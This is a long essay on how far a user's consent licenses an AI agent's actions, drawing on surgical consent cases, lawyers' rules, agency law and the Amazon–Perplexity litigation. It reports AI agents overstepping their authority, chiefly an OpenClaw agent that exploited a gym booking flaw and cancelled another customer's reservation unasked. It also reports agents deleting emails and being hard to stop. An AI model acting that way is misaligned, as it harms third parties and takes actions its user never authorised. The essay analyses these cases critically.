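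The bridge case is harder because the person is refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because of a simple misunderstanding, when there isn't time to correct it. Like the person at the bridge, he would presumably agree if he understood, but medical practice forbids strapping him down and operating. One explanation is that he keeps the final say over his body even when he is mistaken. People disagree about how far this applies to money or email. An agent that thinks its user has misunderstood something can usually tell her so in a sentence, so it has little excuse for overriding her.

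### Predicting an answer and getting one

Bioethicists have started to discuss machines that predict whether patients would be glad to have had a treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse a treatment even when a reliable algorithm or language model predicts they would be glad of it, citing Annette Rid and David Wendler (2010) and Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues (2024).

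There is a good case for using predictions when a patient can't decide for herself. Somebody has to guess what she would want, and if an algorithm's predictions are more accurate than her relatives' guesses, she is more likely to get the treatment she would have chosen. Enoch's distinction suggests a reservation, because an algorithm might predict her choice correctly from her age and religion without using anything she has ever thought about. Its answer would match hers, but it is less clear whether it would reflect her commitments. Her relatives might be right less often and still know more about her reasons.

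If a patient who can decide for herself refuses an operation, and the algorithm predicts that she would later be glad to have had it, the doctor has an excellent reason to talk to her again but does not have her consent. Being glad afterwards differs from agreeing beforehand, since the operation itself may change how she feels about it. A consequentialist may think her future gladness matters more than her present refusal, but should then say openly that the doctor is overriding her.

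Even a perfect prediction that Emily would say yes would not be equivalent to her permission. An accurate opinion poll doesn't entitle a government to skip the election, because votes put somebody in office as well as showing people's views. On Ripstein's view of ownership, permission works similarly. Emily's yes would change what the agent may do, whereas by predicting it the agent only learns how she would use that power.

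If the agent asks Emily instead of predicting her answer, she may also notice a reason neither of them had considered for keeping an email, and her answer may show that the agent was wrong about her. A consequentialist can count both effects in favour of asking, though for a handful of promotional emails the interruption probably outweighs them.

The deontologist doesn't have to require the agent to ask about every email. Emily can tell it to delete anything it is sure she would delete. Her actual consent then covers the promotions, and the agent's knowledge of her habits helps it stay within that consent. Until she says something like this, the agent may know exactly what she wants and still lack her permission to do it. Even if she could approve the deletions afterwards, as the law sometimes allows, that decision would also be hers.

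## What do the rules for surgeons, lawyers and commercial agents show?

A surgical patient agrees to an operation, and once she is under anaesthetic the surgeon makes every decision without her. Lawyers and commercial agents also take many steps that their clients never hear about. Courts and professional bodies have had a long time to work out how far such permission extends and what the person acting owes the person who gave it.

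### The other ear

Anna Mohr went to Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. As Justice Brown recounted in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), he found a large polyp and signs of diseased bone, and she agreed to let him remove them. He couldn't examine her left ear fully because something was blocking it, and she went to hospital believing it was healthy. Once she was unconscious, he examined both ears again. The right was better than he had expected, and the left was worse, with a perforated eardrum and dead bone in the middle ear. He showed it to another doctor, whom Mohr had asked to attend, and then operated on the left ear instead. The court accepted that he did this skilfully. Mohr said the operation had badly damaged her hearing, and she sued him for assault and battery.

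The Minnesota Supreme Court compared Mohr's consent to a contract. A patient who weighs the risks of a particular operation and agrees to it authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further." Within that limit, the surgeon has almost complete freedom to choose his methods. Williams could make each cut on Mohr's right ear without asking her, but he needed her consent to operate on the left.

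Brown allowed two exceptions. If an injured person is unconscious and needs prompt surgery, the law treats consent as implied, and a doctor may do what is reasonably necessary to save life or limb. A surgeon may also extend an authorised operation if he discovers during it an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health. Williams didn't clearly qualify for either exception. He had found the disease by examining the left ear after deciding that the right ear didn't need the planned operation, and the jury had to decide whether the danger was immediate.

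The traveller's old ticket is closer to the second exception, because the agent found the problem while doing what she had asked. But a lost fare doesn't endanger her health, and she is in a meeting, where she can answer a message in seconds. Asking Mohr would have meant waking her from the anaesthetic and perhaps putting her under again another day.

Williams also argued that he couldn't have committed battery, because he had meant well and done the work properly. The court held that, in a civil case, an unauthorised operation was wrongful even without negligence or bad intent, though its benefits and the surgeon's good faith affected how much he had to pay. A deontologist could treat Emily's deleted emails in the same way.

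The first jury awarded Mohr $14,322.50, which the trial judge set aside as excessive. A second jury awarded $3,500, but the trial court overrode that verdict, apparently because it thought the left ear had been an emergency. Justice Lewis reversed that decision in the second *Mohr v. Williams* opinion (1906), though he left Williams free to ask for another trial. Lewis asked why, if the ear was so urgent, Williams had not examined it properly for nearly three weeks after noticing the blockage.

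Lewis also considered Davis, who had felt the dead bone with a probe and hadn't objected to the operation. Davis was there to guard against the effects of the anaesthetic and had no authority to consent for Mohr. Likewise, an AI model that reviews another agent's actions can't consent for the traveller unless she has authorised it to.

### What a lawyer may decide alone

A lawyer can usually reach his client, so professional rules have to specify when he should consult her. In the United States, states base these rules on a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. Under Rule 1.2 (*Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021), the client decides the objectives and the lawyer consults her about the means. He may also do whatever she has implicitly authorised by hiring him. The client decides whether to settle, and in a criminal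 case she also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

Objectives and means are hard to separate in practice. According to the official comments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, clients tend to defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, and lawyers tend to defer to clients on expense and concern for third persons. In the traveller's case, which airline site to search first is a technical matter, but giving up the old ticket is an expense, and the note to her client affects a third person. A lawyer in the agent's place would probably run the searches without asking, but check with her before giving up the ticket or sending the note.

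According to the comments in the New Hampshire courts' *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*, whether a lawyer must consult a client before acting depends on how important the action is and how feasible consultation is. During a trial, the lawyer may have to decide immediately, but must then make a reasonable effort to tell the client what was done. For routine matters, the lawyer and client can agree on occasional reports.

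Importance and feasibility correspond roughly to L and c in the act-or-ask formula. But the rule for settlement offers has no counterpart to p, the chance that the client wants the action. A lawyer who is 99.9% sure that his client would accept an offer must still tell her about it, unless she has already said what she would accept or authorised him to decide. That duty wouldn't follow from the formula alone, though a rule consequentialist could defend it.

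The rules also let a client give her lawyer standing permission for specific actions at the outset. The lawyer may rely on it until she revokes it or circumstances change materially. If she says to accept any offer above $50,000 and a new witness then doubles the value of her claim, the lawyer should ask her again before accepting $51,000. The "Allow Always" setting that Matt Robb chose for his Marketplace messages had no obvious limit for changed circumstances. An AI agent could apply one by asking again when the facts no longer resemble those the user had in mind.

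A lawyer may sometimes delay telling a client something if the client is likely to react rashly, but never for the lawyer's own convenience or anyone else's. By that standard, a company may not suppress an agent's question to make its product look better.

### Authority and loyalty

Agency law covers people who do business for others more generally, such as auctioneers and brokers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out its main rules in the United States. An agency relationship exists when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under her control. The principal keeps this control after the agent starts work. With a few exceptions, she can revoke his authority even if she promised not to, and the revocation takes effect when he has notice of it.

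An agent has actual authority to take an action if, when he takes it, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to. *Agency* (2025), a chapter in an open law textbook, gives a more detailed version of this rule, in which the authority extends to whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol. If the agent knows what the principal meant by her words, he must follow that meaning. Otherwise, he must interpret them as a reasonable person in his position would.

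In one of the textbook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, Paul's enemy from school, slips in a clause that requires Paul to arbitrate his claims over the old bullying. Adam has authority to sign an ordinary purchase agreement but not this one. AI agents will often face a similar problem, because almost every booking requires accepting someone's terms and conditions. The traveller's request presumably covers the airline's usual terms on baggage and refunds, but not a clause that gives up an unrelated claim.

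The rule resembles Dougherty's evidential account of consent because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes when he acts. Ichikawa thought it odd that on that account a person's consent could grow while she did nothing. It seems less odd for legal authority to grow this way, since courts have to decide whether the agent could properly go ahead given the information he had.

An agent can also commit his principal without her permission if her own words or conduct give an outsider reason to believe that he may act for her. This is called apparent authority. The man who came to collect Robb's keyboard had been dealing with what looked like Robb himself. If the same reasoning applies to software, Robb could have owed the man the keyboard and could still have complained that Meta's agent had no permission to make the deal.

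In return for this latitude, the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. He may not take payments from third parties for work he does for her, or use her property or confidential information for his own purposes. He must also make a reasonable effort to tell her facts he knows she would want.

The principal can agree to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only under strict conditions. The agent must deal with her fairly and disclose the material facts, unless she has made clear that she doesn't want to know them. Her consent must also concern either a specific act or a type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. She can therefore decline the details, like the volunteers in Sreenivasan's argument, but she can't give the agent blanket permission to be disloyal. Terms that let a company's travel agent favour "partners" in any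 way it liked would probably fail this test, while terms that said the agent took commissions from certain airlines might pass.

### Approving it afterwards

If an agent acts without authority, the principal may still ratify the act. The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming an earlier act, which then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal juries, *4.7 Ratification*, requires the principal to have consciously decided to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events. California's version, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, adds that the principal can't accept only the benefits of a transaction.

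The traveller could ratify the cancellation of her ticket by reading an honest report of what the agent did, including the lost fare, and saying she is happy with it. Boarding the new flight wouldn't be enough if nobody had told her about the cancellation. Emily hasn't ratified the deletion of the emails, because she never notices it.

Building an agent that acts first and seeks approval later would be a mistake. A human agent who does this may have to pay for the loss if the principal refuses to approve. An AI agent bears no such risk, so the company would have to cover the cost, perhaps by refunding the fare. Even if the user approves, a deontologist may say that she has accepted the result and forgiven the agent, but did not permit the act when it happened.

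### When the agent brings in help

The traveller's agent might give part of the job to another agent. The law usually doesn't let an agent pass on his authority, but *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes two exceptions. An agent may appoint a sub-agent if the principal's words or actions give him reason to believe that she consents, or in an emergency, when he can't reach her and has to protect her interests. The first agent remains responsible to her for what the sub-agent does, and the sub-agent owes duties to both of them.

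Lawyers have a similar rule. Training materials from the Faculty of Federal Advocates include a comment that a lawyer should ordinarily get the client's informed consent before bringing in lawyers from outside the firm. The comment doesn't cover colleagues in the same firm, whose help a client probably expects.

AI agents already create sub-agents, and according to Kolt, even an early agent called AutoGPT could do so. The definition of an AI agent in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes agents created by other agents, even as copies of themselves. The lawyers' distinction between colleagues and outsiders is helpful here. Suppose the traveller's agent starts three copies of itself to search three airlines, all in the same software and under the same limits. This is like asking colleagues for help, and her request plausibly covers it. If the agent wants to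 send her itinerary and passport details to another company's agent, it should ask her first, because she has never dealt with that company and doesn't know whose interests its agent serves.

An agent has to pass on her limits even to copies of itself, because a copy can't follow the instruction "ask before giving up a ticket" if it never receives it. A sub-agent also shouldn't have more authority than the agent that created it. Otherwise, an agent that wasn't allowed to cancel tickets could create one that was. An order to stop must reach all of them too, which could be difficult given that Summer Yue had trouble stopping a single agent.

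The rule about responsibility is harder to apply, since software can't compensate anyone for a sub-agent's mistake. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show an AI agent had authorisation to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Five agents in a chain could all have working credentials even though the traveller had agreed only to the first.

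### Agents that nobody can sue

Strictly speaking, the traveller's AI agent isn't an agent in law. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The comment includes the qualifier "at present", and legal scholars disagree about whether it is right. Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems that AI agents raise, which doesn't require the law to apply to them directly. He then argues that the usual remedies won't solve those problems.

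The problems are mostly familiar ones, such as hidden information, vague instructions and divided loyalty. With human agents, the law and employers rely on incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that any of these will work well:

- Pay and fines influence people who want money. Software could be designed to want money, but then it would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus doesn't fix.
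- AI agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor, and constant supervision would defeat the purpose of using them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways.
- An AI agent has no savings or freedom to lose and needn't care about its reputation. Someone can switch it off, but that may be costly if a business depends on it.

Mohr could sue her surgeon, Williams, and a client can dismiss her lawyer. If patients and clients give professionals so much latitude partly because they can hold them to account, a user's consent should probably give an AI agent less latitude, even when it is worded the same way.

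A consequentialist might reply that penalties are only a way to get good behaviour, and that software can sometimes do better. For example, a program that blocks all deletions protects Emily's inbox more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit. This is a good reply for limits that someone can write down in advance, but it doesn't help much with judgements such as whether a client would mind an email.

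People can also hold the company responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But suing a company over a €200 ticket is rarely worthwhile, and the company's interests may conflict with the customer's. Kolt notes that private, for-profit corporations develop the most advanced agents. Even an agent with no interests of its own might use a customer's confidential information to personalise marketing or train new models. He raises the possibility of presuming that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user.

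### Is the agent just her way of acting?

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, make a case for treating the AI agent as the user's means of doing what she is already entitled to do. (Kolt is one of the co-authors.) They are mainly concerned with websites that block AI agents, but their argument applies more widely:

1. The user is entitled to use a service.
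2. A delegate who exercises someone's entitlement doesn't claim a new one of its own.
3. An AI agent that stays within the scope she authorised is exercising her entitlement.
4. So there should be a strong presumption against blocking the agent.

They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, and to a web browser. They argue that it shouldn't matter to a website whether a customer uses an agent, just as it shouldn't matter which browser she uses. One objection is that a website may forbid a customer to share her account with a friend. They reply that the friend would get something he would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer.

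If they are right, nobody has to show that the traveller's agent has its own right to cancel her ticket, because she has that right. But the third step assumes that the agent stays within the scope she authorised, which is the point in doubt. She is entitled to cancel all her bookings and write to all her clients, but the argument doesn't show which of these things she has asked the agent to do.

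The comparisons are also imperfect. The relative decides because the patient can't, whereas the traveller can answer her phone. A browser opens the page she chooses but doesn't decide whether a non-refundable ticket is worth keeping, as an agent might. Pattison and colleagues themselves use agency law to explain when an AI agent has gone too far, for instance by collecting training data for its maker while running a user's errand. That example weakens their reply about the friend, since the agent's maker could gain from the visit even if the agent doesn't.

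Both views can be partly right. It makes sense to treat the agent as the traveller's way of acting when it deals with the airline. But the agent also makes choices on her behalf, so she needs the protections that principals have in her relationship with the company that supplies it.

Treating an AI agent purely as a tool could also leave users with more of the blame. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who notes that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if the Australian man's agent was only a tool, it is harder for him to deny that he removed the other customer from the gym's waitlist, even though he had asked only for help moving up it. Chesterman doesn't think agency law is the answer, because it presumes that the AI system itself bears some responsibility.

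## What may not be delegated, and who else must consent?

The customer whom the Australian gym-goer's agent removed from the waiting list had not agreed to anything, whether or not the law treats the agent as a tool. Mohr, the traveller and the lawyer's client had each given someone some permission, and the dispute was about how far it went. A third party hasn't given any, and the user can't give it for them, however carefully she words her request.

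### The customer at the front of the list

In August 2026, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported the case of Andrew, a man in the AI industry who asked an OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. According to the Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent found a way to book him weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him to the top of the waitlist for a class later that week. The agent found that the gym's software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He told the agent to undo it, but it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent apologised and explained that the other customer would have to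 rejoin the list.

The agent made two mistakes, which concern different people. Andrew had asked only whether something was possible, and the agent overreached by doing part of it. If he had replied, "Yes, take them off the list," the agent would have stayed within its instructions, but the customer in first place would have been no better off. Consent waives only the consenting person's own claims, and Andrew had no claim over anyone else's place. So for a deontologist, users can never permit an agent to do more than they are entitled to do themselves.

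Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) asks whether Andrew was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off". On the deontological view, he didn't need to state those limits, because no instruction from him could have permitted either act.

This limit applies only when an agent would infringe someone's claim, not whenever it would leave someone worse off. If the traveller's agent buys the last seat on a flight, another person who wanted it has no grounds for complaint. The gym customer, however, had a claim to keep their place until they gave it up or the gym took it away under its rules.

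It is less clear whether the traveller's consent is enough to let an agent search her mailbox. A colleague who wrote to her about an illness meant to tell her, but an agent that searches the whole mailbox may send the message to an AI company's computers. Senders know that busy people have assistants who read their business mail, so they can hardly object when software reads a message about a meeting. They are less likely to expect software to read something they told her in confidence. Her permission covers her own claim to privacy but not theirs. An agent that searches only for the airline's name would avoid most of the problem.

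### Can software wrong anyone?

The agent may not have wronged the other customer, though it is natural to say that it did. Wronging someone usually means breaching a duty, and on the common view only someone who can understand duties and act on them has any. Animals and small children don't have duties on this view, and presumably OpenClaw doesn't either.

It is hard to accept that the customer just had bad luck and nobody wronged them, because they can reasonably expect an apology, which nobody would owe if a storm had brought down the gym's computers. The philosopher Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate a right, because no moral constraint applies to it.

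Looking for a person who had a duty seems more promising. Andrew never ordered the removal, and whoever built the agent probably never imagined it, so neither is to blame in the way a thief is. Still, people can owe something for harm they indirectly cause without meaning to, as a dog's owner does when the dog bites a visitor. Andrew seems to have agreed. He tried to have the place restored, then told the agent to write an email warning the software's provider about the flaw.

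The same reading applies to Emily's deleted emails. A deontologist who says that Emily's agent wronged her may mean this as a complaint against the company that released an agent likely to do such things.

### Does the website have to agree too?

A website's owner is also a third party. When the traveller's agent logs in to her airline account, it uses the airline's computers, and her permission alone may not be enough.

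The leading case on this is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and, in November 2025, sued under a federal law against computer hacking. Amazon could rely on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, explained in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their login details with that company. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site.

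The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. The statute applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) concludes that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant as her tool. Comet runs on her machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Facebook case didn't settle the matter, because the court there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

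The decision is narrow, though it seems to support the view of Pattison and colleagues that an AI agent merely exercises its user's entitlements. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways or on other facts, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the customer is the one entering the store, she also has to follow its rules. If those rules forbid agents, she can't authorise one to shop there for her, just as Andrew couldn't authorise his to clear the waitlist.

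Amazon has since relied more on those rules. The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint and began blocking Meta's Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Muse users saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had cut parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The courts haven't finally decided whether a platform's permission is necessary.

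Few customers read a shop's conditions before accepting them, which weakens the popup's appeal to agreement. Anyone who doubts that Matt Robb's click on "Allow Always" showed Meta much about what he wanted should also doubt what a click on Amazon's terms shows. Amazon has a better argument from ownership, since a shopkeeper can turn away a customer's assistant without showing that the customer agreed to this. Amazon compares agents such as Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it thinks should respect a business's decision not to take part. By the ownership argument, the traveller's airline could refuse to deal with her agent even if she had never seen the airline's conditions.

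A consequentialist would want to know what the refusal does for customers. Amazon told the court that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. Smith found the evidence for both weak, and thought that an injunction would reduce consumers' choice. If that is right, Amazon's refusal may mostly protect its control over what shoppers see. (Perplexity had accused Amazon of objecting because agents don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.)

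Amazon's complaint about concealment is harder to dismiss. Perplexity chose not to have its assistant send a standard label telling websites that the user has activated an AI agent. The label would have let Amazon block the assistant, which gives Perplexity an obvious reason for omitting it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself either. Even someone who thinks websites should normally admit agents can accept that a website's owner can't agree or refuse without knowing that an agent is visiting.

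### Can an agent agree on her behalf?

If the agent ticks a box marked "I agree", has the traveller agreed?

Under European law, consent always comes from a person. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes the agent as a technical means of expressing its user's will. The user is bound only if the agent acts within the authority she gave it and the website follows the usual rules for online contracts, such as giving her a chance to review and correct the order. If the agent exceeds that authority, she generally isn't bound, except in cases of apparent authority. The European Union is also introducing digital identity wallets that could carry proof of an agent's authority, such as permission for X to spend up to €100 on Y's behalf, which a merchant could check online.

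Such a proof would help the merchant, but it doesn't show that the user understood what she was authorising or explain how a click she never made can count as her consent. There seem to be two ways such a click could count.

The agent's click might express a decision the traveller has already made, as when a secretary signs a letter for her. This explanation works for the airline's ordinary terms, which she expected to accept. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor, told The Indian Express that people may come to see agents as an extension of themselves, though he called the idea very speculative. Even if they do, an unexpected clause is a problem for this explanation, because the traveller has made no decision about it.

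Otherwise the agent has to act as her proxy and make a decision that counts as hers. A patient may leave decisions about her treatment to her family, and a homeowner going abroad may authorize a friend to sell her house. So people can delegate the power to consent, at least over money and property and sometimes over medical care.

Some decisions require a person's own consent and can't be delegated. Most people think that no one can consent to sex on behalf of another adult, even one who has asked them to decide. That adult's own willingness at the time makes the act permissible, so someone else's decision can't replace it. Joining a drug trial is probably closer to this than to selling a house, since the volunteer's body is involved and she may change her mind when she sees the needle. An AI agent could find suitable trials for her and fill in the forms, but she should give the consent herself.

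An agent may improve a consumer's consent to ordinary terms. It can read all 30 pages, which she wouldn't, and point out the one clause she might object to. But if it just ticks a box saying "I have read and understood", the statement is true of her only if the agent's reading counts as her own. Rida thinks the law should neither expect more expertise from a consumer because software assisted her nor treat her as having made no choice. A mistake caused by the agent's faulty recommendation could still invalidate her consent if courts applied their usual tests.

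### Rights she may be unable to give up

Some philosophers think there are things a person can't permit even when they affect no one else. Their standard case is a competent adult who agrees to become someone's slave for life. Mill thought no one should enforce such a contract, because his reason for leaving people's choices alone was their freedom, and a person who sells herself gives up all future use of it. Kant argued that the contract would be self-defeating, because a slave would no longer be a person who could owe anyone anything, including obedience to the contract. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, by contrast, thought a free society would let people sell themselves.

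Mill's argument may rule out too much. Joining the army or taking out a mortgage also gives up future freedom in a single act, and few people think those agreements are void. Slavery seems different because it covers everything, lasts for life and removes every means of getting out. In delegation, the right to revoke is the means of getting out. An irrevocable permission to spend €600 would be a nuisance for the traveller. An irrevocable permission over all her accounts and correspondence would have the same three features as slavery, though it would be much milder. That is a reason to think she can waive her claim to be asked but can't permanently waive her right to start being asked again.

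A complete ban on irrevocable permissions would be too strict, though. A gambler can ask a casino to turn her away for a year, even if she later begs to come in. The arrangement serves her own aims, covers one activity and is temporary. The traveller might tell her agent on Monday not to let her cancel the trip out of nerves on Thursday. But on Thursday the agent may be unable to tell nerves from a new reason to cancel, such as a sick child. It could wait a few hours, ask again and then do what she says. Unless a refund deadline is about to pass, the delay does her little harm, and she keeps the final say.

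### Decisions that may need a person

Another proposed limit comes from debates about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. It concerns decisions about whether to harm someone, and whom.

The argument is that a person who makes such a decision well recognises that somebody's rights are at stake, can weigh those rights against other considerations in a situation she has never met before, and cares about getting it right. A current AI system may reach the same verdict without any of this, by following rules that mimic moral duties. A correct verdict is therefore not enough if it matters that whoever decides understands what is at stake.

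How much a machine's lack of a conscience matters depends on the decision. Few people mind a machine sorting recycling, but many would want a human judge to decide whether they go to prison.

A critic can point out that real judges are often tired or biased. If a machine passed fairer sentences, keeping human judges would mean that somebody spends extra years in prison just so that a human can decide. The argument for human judges is strongest when the machine and the person are about equally good, and it weakens as the machine's advantage grows. A defender might add that people could still be involved in other ways, such as hearing every appeal.

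A principal's consent can't remove someone else's claim to have a person make a decision. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to choose which of three tenants to evict. If anyone has such a claim, the tenants do, and the landlord can't waive it for them. The tenants could waive it themselves, perhaps because they trust the software more than they trust the landlord.

### When a mistake would be too costly

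Consequentialists have no list of decisions that must stay with the user, but they can reach some of the same limits by counting losses. Suppose the traveller's agent is considering moving €50,000 of her savings. Asking her would cost her €0.50, and she would certainly catch a mistake if asked. Under the act-or-ask formula, the agent should act alone only if the chance that she doesn't want the transfer is below 1 in 100,000.

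No agent could learn that from her habits. If it had made 300 similar decisions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be nearly 1%, and at that rate asking her is worth almost €500. It would need about 300,000 decisions without a mistake to be reasonably sure of meeting the standard. In practice, an agent following the formula would therefore always ask about very large sums.

Irreversible steps are similar. If the agent permanently deletes her photographs, she loses whatever they were worth to her, which the agent can hardly estimate. But a consequentialist won't treat irreversibility as an absolute bar. If her bank warns of a fraud in progress and she can't be reached, the agent should probably cancel her card at once, even if she can never use that card again.

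When the harm falls on other people, as in the gym case, a consequentialist may struggle to say what was wrong. If one place in the class opened up, it would go to the person who had been second on the list instead of the person who had been first. Somebody attends either way, and Andrew and two others each moved up. The other customer's annoyance and the trouble of rejoining the list count against the removal, but both are fairly small.

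A rule consequentialist has a better explanation. If everybody's agent could cancel other people's reservations, places would go to whoever had the most aggressive software, and nobody could rely on a booking. The class would be no bigger, and everyone would have to work harder to defend their place. Bill Simpson-Young, who heads an Australian AI safety organisation, made a related point in comments to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation quoted by Engadget. He said that the world already runs on software full of holes, and that it breaks down when capable agents can operate at scale and speed. The gym's flaw presumably did little damage while nobody was looking for it.

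### The same mistake a million times

Scale matters even when every agent tries to do what its own user wants. If a human assistant misunderstands a type of ticket, one employer loses money, but a million agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day.

Suppose each of a million agents has a 1% chance of wrongly cancelling a booking. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about 10,000 of them. If they all depend on one shared flaw, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a million. The expected number is the same, so the formula gives the same result for each agent in both cases. A consequentialist who looks at one user at a time will therefore miss that an airline could probably fix 10,000 mistaken cancellations but might collapse under a million.

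Shared flaws are also cheaper to find. If the company had its agents ask 100 of their users before cancelling, a shared flaw would produce 100 mistaken proposals. Even if those users noticed only 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 14 people would object. At €0.50 each, the questions would cost €50. So an agent may have good reason to ask a question that isn't worth asking for its own user's sake. A deontologist would want the company to tell those 100 people why they were being interrupted.

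Delegation can also make the user less able to decide for herself, as Mitchell and colleagues warned, and Mill before them. How much this matters depends on the skill. The traveller loses little if she forgets how to compare fares, but if she stops judging what to say to her clients, she may lose an ability her job depends on.

A consequentialist could respond by having the agent leave her a few of the decisions she needs to practise making. Research described in The Indian Express suggests that many users might welcome this. People were more willing to adopt moderately autonomous agents, because too little autonomy made an agent seem less useful and too much reduced their sense of freedom and control. Like the other consequentialist limits, this one no longer applies if the benefits of delegating are large enough. Somebody whose disability makes online forms exhausting may reasonably hand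 over all of them.

### Do people behave worse through an agent?

People who would hesitate to take advantage of someone themselves may find it easier when software carries out the act. Tontrup and Sprigman tested this in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* with a dictator game, a standard experiment in which one participant divides money, here $10, and the other has to accept the result. The participant dividing the money could involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer. If they did, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code they needed.

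About 35% of participants chose to involve ChatGPT, and they gave the recipient significantly less money. People who cared more about others were more likely to use it than more self-interested people. So were people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that delegation made it morally easier to be selfish.

Participants chose whether to use the AI, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of delegating from differences between people who delegated and people who didn't. The AI probably didn't just attract selfish people, since the more generous types used it more, but some participants may have already decided to give less and then used the AI as an excuse. The sums were also small, and the effect may not hold when someone delegates a whole task and isn't thinking about sharing anything.

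If the effect carries over, it matters most for people outside the arrangement. A user who tells an agent to "get me a better place" doesn't have to picture the person who will lose theirs. A consequentialist should count that against letting agents act on vague goals. A deontologist would say that the user owes the other person just as much, even if she feels that the AI shares the responsibility. Before acting, an agent could reduce the temptation by telling the user who would lose out, even when her wishes are clear.

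### Where each view draws the line

The two views often reach the same verdict for different reasons. They disagree most clearly about the savings, where deontology is more permissive.

| Case | Deontology | Consequentialism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user tells his agent to remove another customer from a waitlist | Forbidden, because he can't waive someone else's claim | Wrong as a general practice, because nobody could rely on a booking, though a single removal may do little harm |
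| An agent accepts an airline's usual terms | Permissible, because booking the flight includes it | Permissible, because asking would cost more than it prevents |
| A user gives an agent lifelong control of all her accounts and gives up the right to revoke it | Probably invalid, because she would lose any means of getting out | Almost always a bad idea, because her needs and the agent's reliability may change |
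| An agent moves a user's life savings under a clear standing permission | Permissible, because the money is hers and she agreed | It should ask again, because even a tiny chance of a mistake is too costly |
| An AI system decides on a prison sentence | Many would require a person, because the defendant has a claim to a decision by someone who understands what is at stake | Permissible if the sentences are better overall, after counting the risk of one flaw affecting thousands of cases |

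## Can one rule for standing permissions satisfy both views?

A deontologist and a consequentialist who disagree about the traveller's savings might still accept the same rule for her agent. Under the most common compromise, the agent may take only actions the user has consented to, and it chooses the one with the best expected results.

Computer scientists have formalized this idea. *Bounded Morality* (2026) ranks permitted plans by the value of their results and scores any plan that breaks a rule at minus infinity, so no benefit can make up for the breach. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to software that learns from rewards. The agent keeps its goal but looks for the best way to reach it within the norms.

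The agent can still use the act-or-ask formula to decide whether a permitted action is worth a question, but the formula can't make an action permitted. *Bounded Morality* also identifies a drawback. More rules apply to a plan as it involves more people and runs for longer, so there may be no permitted plan left. The agent then has to go back to its user.

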